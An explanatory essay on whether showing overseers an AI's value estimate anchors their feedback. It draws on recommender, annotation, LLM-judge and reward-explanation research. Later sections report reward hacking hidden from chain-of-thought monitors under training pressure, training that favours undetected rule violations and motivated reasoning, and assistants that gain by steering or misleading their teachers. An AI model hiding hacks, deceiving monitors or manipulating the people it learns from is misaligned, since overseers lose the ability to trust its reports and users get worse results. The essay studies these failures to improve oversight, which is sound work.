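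When a learner displays its estimate of how much a user likes brevity, a user who thinks the estimate is too high will start giving more thumbs-downs. So will a user who gradually realises that they like brevity less than they thought. The learner cannot tell these users apart from their ratings alone.

The learner can do better if it knows what people saw and what they concluded from it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person evaluates an AI's code and misses a security flaw. The learner can sometimes still infer the correct objective from this mistaken feedback if it knows how the evaluator forms beliefs about what the AI did. For a display of the AI's value estimate, the equivalent would be a tested model of how people interpret what they see.

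## Whether seeing an estimate pulls judgements towards it

A learner can correct for the effect of displaying its estimate only if its developer knows how the display changes people's feedback. A teacher who thinks the estimate is too high may push against it on purpose, like the user who kept pressing thumbs-down at 7.7. But the estimate may also anchor the teacher's opinion without the teacher noticing, which distorts feedback in the opposite direction. A user whose taste for brevity is 6 and who sees 7.7 on the screen might report 4 to push back, or 6.6 if anchored.

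Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known demonstration in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical guess was 25 percent if the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 percent if it had stopped at 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number moved the typical guess by 20 percentage points, or about 0.36 per point.

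### Rating something beside a prediction

Online recommender systems are the closest everyday parallel to showing overseers an AI's value estimate. They predict how much someone will like a film, often show the prediction next to the rating buttons, and then learn from the rating.

In Cosley, Lam and colleagues' *Is seeing believing?* (2003), people re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, their new rating tended to move in the same direction. Users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but they still rated towards those predictions. They were rating from memory, so they may have relied on the prediction when they only half remembered a film.

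Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ruled this out by having people rate things they had just seen for the first time. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some first read that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others read a prediction of 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 among people who saw the high prediction, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 among those who saw none. The difference between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations.

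Other participants saw the prediction after the episode, just before they rated it. The gap in ratings between those shown high and low predictions was 0.55, not significantly different from the 0.70 in the groups that saw the prediction beforehand. The prediction therefore seems to affect how people turn an experience into a rating more than it affects the experience itself.

The gap was only 0.25, and not significant, when the researchers described the system as in an early stage of development. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people are pulled less by a system they think is unreliable. However, each group had only about 30 people, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the effect is real, telling overseers that the estimate may be unreliable would be a simple remedy.

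A second experiment, with 197 people, used a real recommender system. Ratings were 0.52 points (0.53 standard deviations) higher when its predictions were raised by 1.5 points than when they were lowered by 1.5. Unaltered predictions did not change the average rating compared with showing no prediction. In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 40 jokes beside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points or left alone. Ratings changed linearly with the shift, by 0.35 points per point. The correlation between shift and rating varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people hardly reacted and others moved slightly the other way.

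*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), by the same researchers, used jokes again and compared seven ways of displaying a prediction. It again found a pull towards the prediction, with all seven displays. The table shows the change in people's average answer divided by the change in the underlying prediction.

| What people judged | Change in the number | Change in the answer | Pull per point |
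|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members, after a wheel spin | 55 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Sitcom, invented prediction shown first | 3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, same prediction from a "tentative" system | 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various TV shows, altered real prediction | 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, 2013 | 3 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Jokes, 2019, precise number | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

This is strong evidence that a displayed prediction can change what people report about their own tastes, because the researchers altered the predictions at random. How much an estimate would sway an overseer is less certain. People have little at stake when they rate a joke, and those who have thought hard about what they want may be harder to sway.

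The pull may also reverse if the displayed estimate is far enough from what the person thinks. *Assimilation and Contrast* reports a laboratory experiment in which the effect of a displayed rating depended on how far it deviated, and some ratings pushed opinions away. A slightly wrong estimate could therefore mislead a teacher more than an absurd one.

### Labelling text beside a model's suggestions

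Developers also ask people to review labels suggested by a language model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 annotators. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

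Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's labels as suggested tags below the excerpt, as tags identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Unaided annotators chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen, while those who saw its labels chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the labels were shown. All five annotators agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and on 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted.

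The annotators did not seem to be approving suggestions without reading them. They were no faster than the unaided group, though they had an extra question to answer about the suggestions, and they did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task. They felt more confident. A developer would therefore not have noticed the change by looking at speed, confidence or a basic attention check.

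Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw suggested tags found 19. The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed, but because the task is subjective, nobody can say which count is right. Schroeder and colleagues did not plant any wrong suggestions, so their experiment can't separate help from anchoring the way the altered predictions could.

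Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, along with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures. Each person checked ten, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which were wrong.

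Two measures a developer might try, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators and early experience of the AI's mistakes, made no real difference. People for whom the AI's first three suggestions were all wrong did about as well afterwards as those for whom they were all right. Perhaps they judged each table afresh, or perhaps some missed the early errors and so had no reason to trust the AI less.

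People rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant the extra effort of supplying the correct figure. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An interface would probably have the same effect if it let overseers confirm the value estimate with one click but asked them for a replacement value when they disagreed.

Among the 1,230 annotators who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more suggestions, including some correct ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how much annotators anchor depends on whom a developer recruits.

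Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people would have missed anyway. Some were hard to spot. Annotators caught 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of errors they could find only by applying the definitions they had been given. A wrong value estimate is more like the second kind, because users can't look up how much they value brevity.

### When the teacher is a model

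Language models now supply much of the feedback that other models learn from, and they can be anchored too. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from the failing range, so it had no relation to the text's quality.

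Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude passed texts 22 percentage points less often and GPT-4.1 14 points less often. Model size did not predict how much scores changed among these eight. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's scores changed more than the 70-billion one's, but the 8-billion one's showed no reliable change. Newer models may behave differently.

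The models did not always behave like the people who rated jokes. GPT-4.1's score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw an earlier score, and whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. For one summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Some of the effect may come from learning that an earlier attempt failed, or from seeing the attempt number, which the researchers did not test separately.

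The models' decisions changed as well as their scores. In a set of 441 marketing messages with human-checked labels, an older classifier had mislabelled 222. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of these errors when it worked alone, but only 11 percent when it saw the old label. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for the messages the classifier had labelled correctly, its accuracy on them fell from 76 to 68 percent.

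Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier judgements removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages but did not improve scores on the one summary tested. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop in that summary's scores about 50% larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt. This works better for a model than for a person, because a model can start each judgement with no memory of an earlier estimate. A developer can also have a model judge the same draft with and without the estimate and measure the difference.

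### Why anchoring is worse in a loop

A single anchored rating is only slightly wrong, but the learner updates on it and then shows the teacher the result. Suppose each rating is a weighted average:

$$x = (1-w)\,v + w\,m$$

Here $v$ is the rating the teacher would give without seeing the estimate, $m$ is the displayed estimate, and $w$ is the pull, the fraction of the gap from $v$ to $m$ that the rating moves. With $v = 6$, $m = 7.7$ and $w = 0.35$, the teacher reports about 6.6.

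Now let the assistant average these reports as Melo and colleagues' learner did, counting its starting estimate as one report. If $e_n$ is its error after $n$ reports and the display is always up to date, then:

$$e_n = e_{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1-w}{n+1}\right)$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives the assistant's error when the user sees nothing. The table compares it with the error at $w = 0.35$, leaving out random noise.

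| What the user sees | After 1 report | After 9 reports | After 40 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| A live display | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| A display stuck at 7.7 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

With a live display, the assistant still reaches the right value, but it needs about 40 reports to do what 9 reports made without seeing the estimate would. With a stale display, the anchored user keeps reporting 6.6, so the assistant's estimate settles there, short of the true value. The user who deliberately pushed against a stale display instead drove the estimate past the true value.

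Anchoring also hides the error it causes. At the start, the assistant's estimate is off by 1.7 but differs from the user's report by only 1.1, so its error looks about a third smaller than it is. Once the assistant with the stale display has settled on 6.6, it predicts every report perfectly. A developer would take this agreement as confirmation that the estimate is right, though much of the agreement comes from the display.

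The labelling experiment shows the same illusion. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels and penalises wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 when compared with the labels of unaided annotators, and 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text.

In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) simulated a recommender system that keeps learning from biased ratings. Large biases did disproportionately more harm than small ones. Briefly altering the predictions for even a few items made the harm much worse and had lasting effects on what users consumed.

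The averaging formula describes people's ratings only roughly. If people literally averaged with a weight of 0.35, their ratings of jokes with unaltered predictions should have clustered about 35 percent more closely around those predictions than their unaided ratings did. The standard deviation fell by only 9 percent, from 1.07 to 0.97. Random variation in how people use a rating scale could hide some of the clustering, but the formula clearly fits average shifts better than individual ratings.

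### Rating first, then looking

The most direct protection is to save the teacher's rating before the estimate appears. In the sitcom experiment, people who had watched the whole episode before they saw a prediction were still pulled towards it, so it is not enough to let a teacher form an impression first.

This protects the first rating completely, but none of these experiments tested a long series of ratings. People can infer little about the next joke from a prediction for one joke, whereas an estimate that someone's taste for brevity is 7.7 applies to every draft they will rate, so once they have seen it they are no longer blind. A developer could at least make the looks less frequent by having the teacher rate a whole batch before each look at the estimate.

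Two overseers could also divide the work. One would see the estimate and choose which drafts would be most informative, and the other would rate those drafts without seeing it. This is untested, and it can't work when the goal is to learn one particular user's taste.

### Showing the estimate to some teachers and not others

A split panel, in which only a random half of the teachers see the estimate, measures anchoring but does not remove it. If the estimate is 7.7, and the average rating is 6.0 among teachers who don't see it and 6.6 among those who do, then seeing the estimate pulls the average about 35% of the way towards it (0.6 divided by 1.7).

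If ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the estimate is one point too high, the comparison needs about 130 ratings in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting a pull of 0.35. It can also miss anchoring altogether when the estimate is too high for some teachers and too low for others, because the pulls cancel out and the averages match, as they did for the unaltered TV predictions. The developer should also check whether individual ratings lie closer to the estimate when teachers can see it.

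In the same way, deliberate pushing can cancel out anchoring in the averages. If half of the teachers who see 7.7 report 6.6 and the other half report 5.4, their average is still 6.0, so the display would look harmless even though it distorted every rating.

Once a developer knows the pull, the learner can try to undo it by solving the formula for $v$:

$$v = \frac{x - w\,m}{1-w}$$

This turns the anchored user's 6.6 back into 6. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores an algorithm that similarly adjusts ratings after people have submitted them. But a correction based on the average pull will be wrong for many individuals. For example, the formula turns a 6 from a user who ignores the display into 5.1. The blind half's ratings need no such correction, so it is safest for the learner to rely mainly on those.

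### Replacing the number

A developer who wants every teacher to see something can choose a display that anchors less. The 2019 experiments moved each prediction up or down by one star, so the two versions differed by two stars:

| Display | Gap between ratings after high and low predictions |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
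| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

Replacing a precise number with a graphic or binary display reduced the gap by roughly 40 percent, but Adomavicius and colleagues stress that no design removed the bias. A binary display may do better partly because it shows less of the change in the prediction.

A follow-up experiment suggests that whether the display and the answer share a format matters more than whether the display is a number. The gap was 0.79 when people saw a number and answered with a number, and 0.70 when both were graphics. When the formats differed, it was 0.55 or 0.49. An answer that is already in the right form is presumably easier to copy. An assistant that asks for a rating from 0 to 10 should therefore avoid showing its estimate on the same scale.

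The most encouraging result comes from displays that omit predicted ratings. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports three laboratory experiments in which lists of recommended items caused no discernible bias in how people rated the items. An assistant could similarly show the draft it would write next without saying how much it expects the user to like it.

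There is less reason to trust explanations. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. An explanation such as "you like short answers" also states the estimate in words. None of the rating experiments tested whether an estimate in words pulls judgements less than a number does.

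Users in the robot-scout game learned little about the robots' values from sample routes alone. If a display avoids anchoring people only because it shows them too little about the estimate, it won't help them correct the estimate either.

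## Whether the display shows what the learner has learned

A teacher can use a display to correct the value estimate only if the display is understandable and matches what the learner has learned. The argument for hiding the estimate also depends on an accurate display, because it rests on the prediction that teachers will react to what the learner believes. A robot with four goals has four weights that an engineer can print on a screen. An assistant built on a language model has no such list of goal weights, and whatever its developer shows instead may be wrong.

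### How much of a reward function people can take in

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward function. They varied the number of features in the function and measured people's understanding and workload. With more features, people understood less and had a higher workload. Stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but with the higher workload mentioned earlier. Among the other methods, grouping features into broader concepts gave the best understanding. For complex reward functions, people also had a lower workload with these groups and rated them more favourably.

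In her thesis, Sanneman tested four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a machine's. The measures reflected two things: whether the two share the same features and weights, and whether they would act alike. In the brevity example, a user who has read the 7.7 may still not know whether the assistant will drop a safety warning to save a sentence. A developer who tests a display should therefore ask people both to recall the numbers and to predict what the assistant will write.

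Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had a computer choose the groups. It looks for the grouping that maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is a situation, $Z$ is the group it falls into and $Y$ is its reward. $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits the group conveys about the reward. $I(X;Z)$ is the number it conveys about the situation, which measures how complex the grouping is. A larger $\beta$ favours simpler groupings.

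Suppose an assistant has learned how much to value brevity separately for each of eight equally common kinds of question, and the values are 9, 9, 8, 8, 3, 3, 2 and 2.

| What the user sees | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One figure (5.5) | 0 bits | 3.0 |
| Two groups (8.5 and 2.5) | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Four groups (9, 8, 3 and 2) | 2 bits | 0 |
| All eight kinds separately | 3 bits | 0 |

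People tried groupings like these in two tasks, one about moving around a grid and one about collecting coloured samples. In both, people had a higher workload when the groupings were more complex, and understood the reward's features less well when the groupings were less accurate. In the grid task, less accurate groupings were also associated with a poorer understanding of how the system would act. There was no such link in the sample task, where the explanations were harder to visualise.

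These experiments measured how well people understood a reward function, not whether they could spot a mistake in it. Grouping can hide some mistakes because it merges whatever the learner values alike. If the assistant wrongly treats questions about medicines like trivia, the display will put both in the group marked 8.5, and the user will see the error only if the display also lists the group's members.

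A display that covers only part of the estimate can also draw attention away from the rest. In the robot-arm study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot recovered the reward better when it told people which feature it was unsure about, provided its inference allowed for some demonstrations being more reliable than others. But people's demonstrations varied more on the features it didn't mention, perhaps because people paid less attention to those features. If the robot had named the wrong feature, people might have been less careful about the one it most needed to learn about.

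Some participants preferred to watch the robot act out what it had learned, because that gave them something concrete to correct. One found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to demonstrate from scratch. Such a correction starts from the robot's own plan, so a learner that treats it as a demonstration from scratch will infer that the person wants something close to what the robot already does.

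### Explanations that expose an untested mistake

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a self-driving car that learns from recorded drives. In these recordings, the driver always stops for a person crossing the road with dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. At least four reward functions fit this data:

| What the car has learned to stop for | Person walking dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
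|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians and dogs (the intended rule) | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Overseers can't tell which rule the car has learned by watching it in familiar situations. More recordings from the same source may not help either. In simulations, the accuracy of the learned reward stopped improving after 128 recordings for simple reward functions and 1,024 for neural networks.

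Their method, REVEALE, queries the car for an explanation of its reward in a familiar situation. The explanation includes a score for each feature's contribution. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the same researchers give sample scores for a car that has learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The car behaves correctly in this situation, but the low score for dogs suggests that it may not stop for a dog alone.

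If the tester rejects the explanation, the system shows a second explanation based on another plausible reward function, and the tester picks whichever is closer to the right reasoning. The system then rules out reward functions that don't fit this choice and repeats the process until every check passes.

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. One kind of explanation, the gradient, shows how much the reward would change if each feature changed slightly. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights $w$, so a tester who could write one exact explanation would reveal the whole reward function. Testers can more realistically choose between two explanations. If the pairs are random, each choice halves the remaining possible reward functions on average, so four choices should remove at least 90 percent of them and seven at least 99 percent.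 Mahmud and colleagues warn that explanations may not be random in practice. In their experiments, accuracy peaked at 64 choices for simple reward functions and 256 for neural networks.

They also tested saliency maps, which show the size of each feature's effect but not whether it is good or bad. With $d$ features, up to $2^d$ reward functions can therefore fit the same map, or 32 for five features. The table shows the average reward in two simulated tasks after the system had learned from the tester's choices. One was the task with the dogs, and the other was crossing a grid with lava, which was absent from the training data.

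| What the system learned from | Dogs | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | −4.19 | −7.72 |
| Recordings and gradient explanations | −2.01 | −2.50 |
| Recordings and saliency maps | −15.6 | −5.50 |
| Best possible | −2.00 | −2.50 |

With saliency maps, the system learned that dogs mattered but couldn't determine whether stopping for them was good or bad, and it did much worse than with no explanations. The maps showed nothing false, so even an accurate display can do harm if it leaves out something the teacher needs.

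Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with people, and their theory assumes the tester always makes the right choice. A real tester might not see why 0.15 for dogs is too low, or might give too much weight to the first explanation.

A passed check establishes that the reward function belongs to two sets:

$$R \in \Delta(D) \cap \Delta(X)$$

$\Delta(D)$ contains the reward functions that rank the training examples correctly, and $\Delta(X)$ contains those whose explanations the tester approves in every situation tested. If the reward is a weighted sum and the explanation is a gradient, the tester learns a lot about untested situations from a pass, because the weights are the same everywhere. For a neural network, a gradient describes only how the reward changes near the tested situation. An assistant could correctly explain why it favours a short answer to a trivia question and still wrongly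 favour a short answer to a question about a drug overdose.

The check also relies on the explanation being faithful, meaning it reflects how the system actually reaches its score. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) warns that saliency maps may not be faithful, because engineers generate them after training. Reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected reward into parts such as speed and safety, is by contrast built into the agent's decision-making during training.

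People may not understand a system even when its explanation is faithful. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested saliency maps and bars showing the parts of the reward with 124 participants. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

### What a developer can show for a language model

Developers usually train a chat assistant with the help of a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's ratings to score answers. The value estimate could therefore be the reward model's scores or an estimate of what the assistant itself has learned to pursue. The scores show what training rewards, but the assistant may have learned to pursue something that just happened to accompany high scores in training. In the car example, that would be like learning to stop for pedestrians with dogs.

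A reward-model score is faithful in a narrow sense, because it is the same number that training uses. But a user who sees a score of 4.2 for a draft can't tell whether it reflects the draft's length, tone or conclusion. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024) address this by showing two courses of action that start from the same point, with the score for each. If a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, one can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. For an assistant, a developer could show the scores of two drafts that differ only in length.

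Wehner and colleagues tested these comparisons on a simulated rescue from a burning building, with a neural network in place of a human reader. The comparisons helped the network predict the scores of new examples, though not perfectly. This is evidence that the comparisons contain useful information. It doesn't show that an overseer could extract it, because people may find the same examples easier or harder to learn from than the network did.

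A developer can also describe the estimate as a written principle. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system in which people judge short clips of an agent, for instance on whether it picks apples respectfully among its neighbours' orchards. A language model then generates a possible reason for their judgements, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and lists other things they could consider, such as whether it helps to pick up rubbish. People can correct the reason and judge the clips again. In two studies with 30 participants, the resulting reward models captured individuals' values significantly more accurately than baseline systems.

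Sentences like these are easy to read and to correct, but they can fit the judgements and still be wrong. If every short draft a user liked also left out the caveats, "likes short answers" and "dislikes caveats" would explain the ratings equally well. The assistant's scores might also follow neither sentence. To find out, a developer could take new drafts, including short ones with caveats and long ones without, score them by the written principle alone, and check whether the reward model ranks them the same way.

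Blair and colleagues also designed their suggestions to make people reconsider what they value. That may produce better-considered answers, but the display can then change the objective it is supposed to help the system learn. The experiment can't show how much of the system's accuracy came from understanding people's original views and how much from helping them form new ones.

The simplest option is to ask the assistant, but a language model learns to describe its aims largely from text and from feedback on its answers, which doesn't guarantee that the description matches its behaviour. The reasoning that many models write before they act is often more informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitoring model could be far better at catching reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting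 flaws in the task) when it read this reasoning than when it had only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it was monitoring. However, reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat on a coding task may not reveal the model's estimate of how much a user values brevity.

Interpretability researchers try to find the estimate in the network's internal activity, which could reveal aims missing from what the model writes. But someone still has to work out what each pattern of activity means, and a partial reading can mislead, as the saliency maps did when they showed that dogs mattered but not in which direction.

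A developer can test any of these substitutes by training an assistant on ratings from an invented user with a known taste, then asking people who don't know that taste to work it out from the display. If the invented user's taste is 6 and readers put it at 8, either the assistant learned the wrong value or the display is misleading. The assistant's drafts should help show which. The test works best if some invented users have unusual tastes, because people could guess common ones without a display.

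### When feedback acts on the display

If developers train a model on feedback about its explanations, the explanations can improve while the behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related words became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

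If these figures all describe the same hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, such words stayed roughly as frequent, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

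This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. The reasoning was about how to complete tasks, not about what a user wants. But an assistant could learn the same lesson about a display. Suppose users see the sentence "I think you like very short answers" and rate it badly. Training on those ratings could teach the assistant to give short answers less often, or just to stop writing that sentence. The second change may be easier to learn, and no one can use the ratings to tell them apart.

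REVEALE also uses feedback on explanations, but it avoids this problem because it computes each explanation from the reward function, so the explanation can't change unless the reward function does. A language model can change what it writes about its aims without changing how it acts. It is therefore safer to train an assistant on ratings of its drafts and use its explanations only for checking. Some systems keep a written summary of the user's tastes and read it before every answer. Correcting that summary at least changes something the assistant uses, although the assistant may not follow it.

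Reasoning may not stay honest even if it is left out of the reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra 10 points, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 50. The average penalty per violation is only 5 points, so training favours breaking the rule. Baum argues that training can similarly favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards a convenient conclusion, even if nobody grades the reasoning. An overseer who read such reasoning would see the justification that worked best in training, which might not be the real reason for the action.

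### Learners that gain by steering their teacher

A learner can also have an incentive to change what its teacher says. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their objective while acting on it. Such an agent scores its actions by whatever objective it ends up learning, so it can sometimes score higher by steering the teacher towards an objective that is easy to satisfy.

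Suppose an assistant will ask a user whether they prefer short or long answers, and will treat the reply as the user's objective. Half of users prefer each. The assistant is better at short answers, so a short answer is worth 10 points to a user who wants one, and a long answer is worth 6 to a user who wants one. An answer of the wrong length is worth nothing. Before asking, the assistant displays an estimate of the user's preference. If it shows its actual estimate, all users report their real preference. If it exaggerates how much the user likes short answers, users who prefer short answers still say so, but 60 percent of those who prefer long answers say they prefer short ones.

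| Display | Users who ask for short answers | Average score by what users say | Average score by what users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Exaggerated | 80% | 9.2 | 6.2 |

The assistant gains 1.2 points by its own measure if it exaggerates, while users lose 1.8. It would exaggerate even if doing so wasted a point's worth of everyone's time, because it would still score itself 8.2, compared with 8 for not exaggerating. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can choose actions that are worse under every objective they might learn.

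They call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which objective it will learn. Let $\rho(r \mid h)$ be the probability that the process gives to reward function $r$ after a history $h$ of everything the agent has done and seen, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,\rho(r \mid h)$$

is the same for every policy. The assistant's process fails this test, because exaggerating raises the average probability of "prefers short answers" from 0.5 to 0.8.

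A process can pass the test and still go wrong. If a confusing form made every user tick the opposite of what they want, half of them would still ask for short answers. The average wouldn't change and the assistant would still score 8, but every user would get answers of the wrong length. The assistant would have no reason to choose a clear form over this one.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

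$$\rho(r \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(r \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Each $\mu$ is one way the world might be, including what the user wants. The agent's actions can affect which evidence it sees, but not which $\mu$ is true. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian learner that expected evidence to move its belief in a particular direction should already have updated that belief.

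In the example, an uninfluenceable assistant would treat the user's taste as a fact and the reply as evidence about it. After an exaggerated display, a request for short answers would raise its probability that the user prefers them from 0.5 to only 0.625, because it knows that some users who ask for them are just going along with the display. It would still write short answers after such a request, and expect to score 6.2 on average. With an honest display it would expect 8, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

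A learner needs the same correction when teachers react to an honest display. Here the correction also removes the incentive to mislead, but only if the assistant interprets replies with the same model of the user that it uses to choose what to show. If it has learned that exaggerated displays produce more requests for short answers, but takes those requests literally, it can still gain by exaggerating.

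If developers reward an assistant for ratings and let it write its own display, training can favour whatever wording leads to higher ratings, even if the assistant doesn't plan this. Developers can remove this incentive by having a fixed program produce the display from the estimate, with no reward for how users respond. The assistant might still steer users through its drafts or questions.

The definition also requires a fact for the learner to discover. A display may change what users want as well as what they report. For example, someone might try short answers because the screen predicted they would like them, and then come to prefer them. The designer then has to decide whether the objective is the user's taste before or after seeing the display. If it is the later taste, the assistant can change the objective by changing the display, and the process is influenceable again. Using the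 earlier taste removes the incentive to do this, but it also makes the assistant ignore a change of mind that the user may sincerely endorse.
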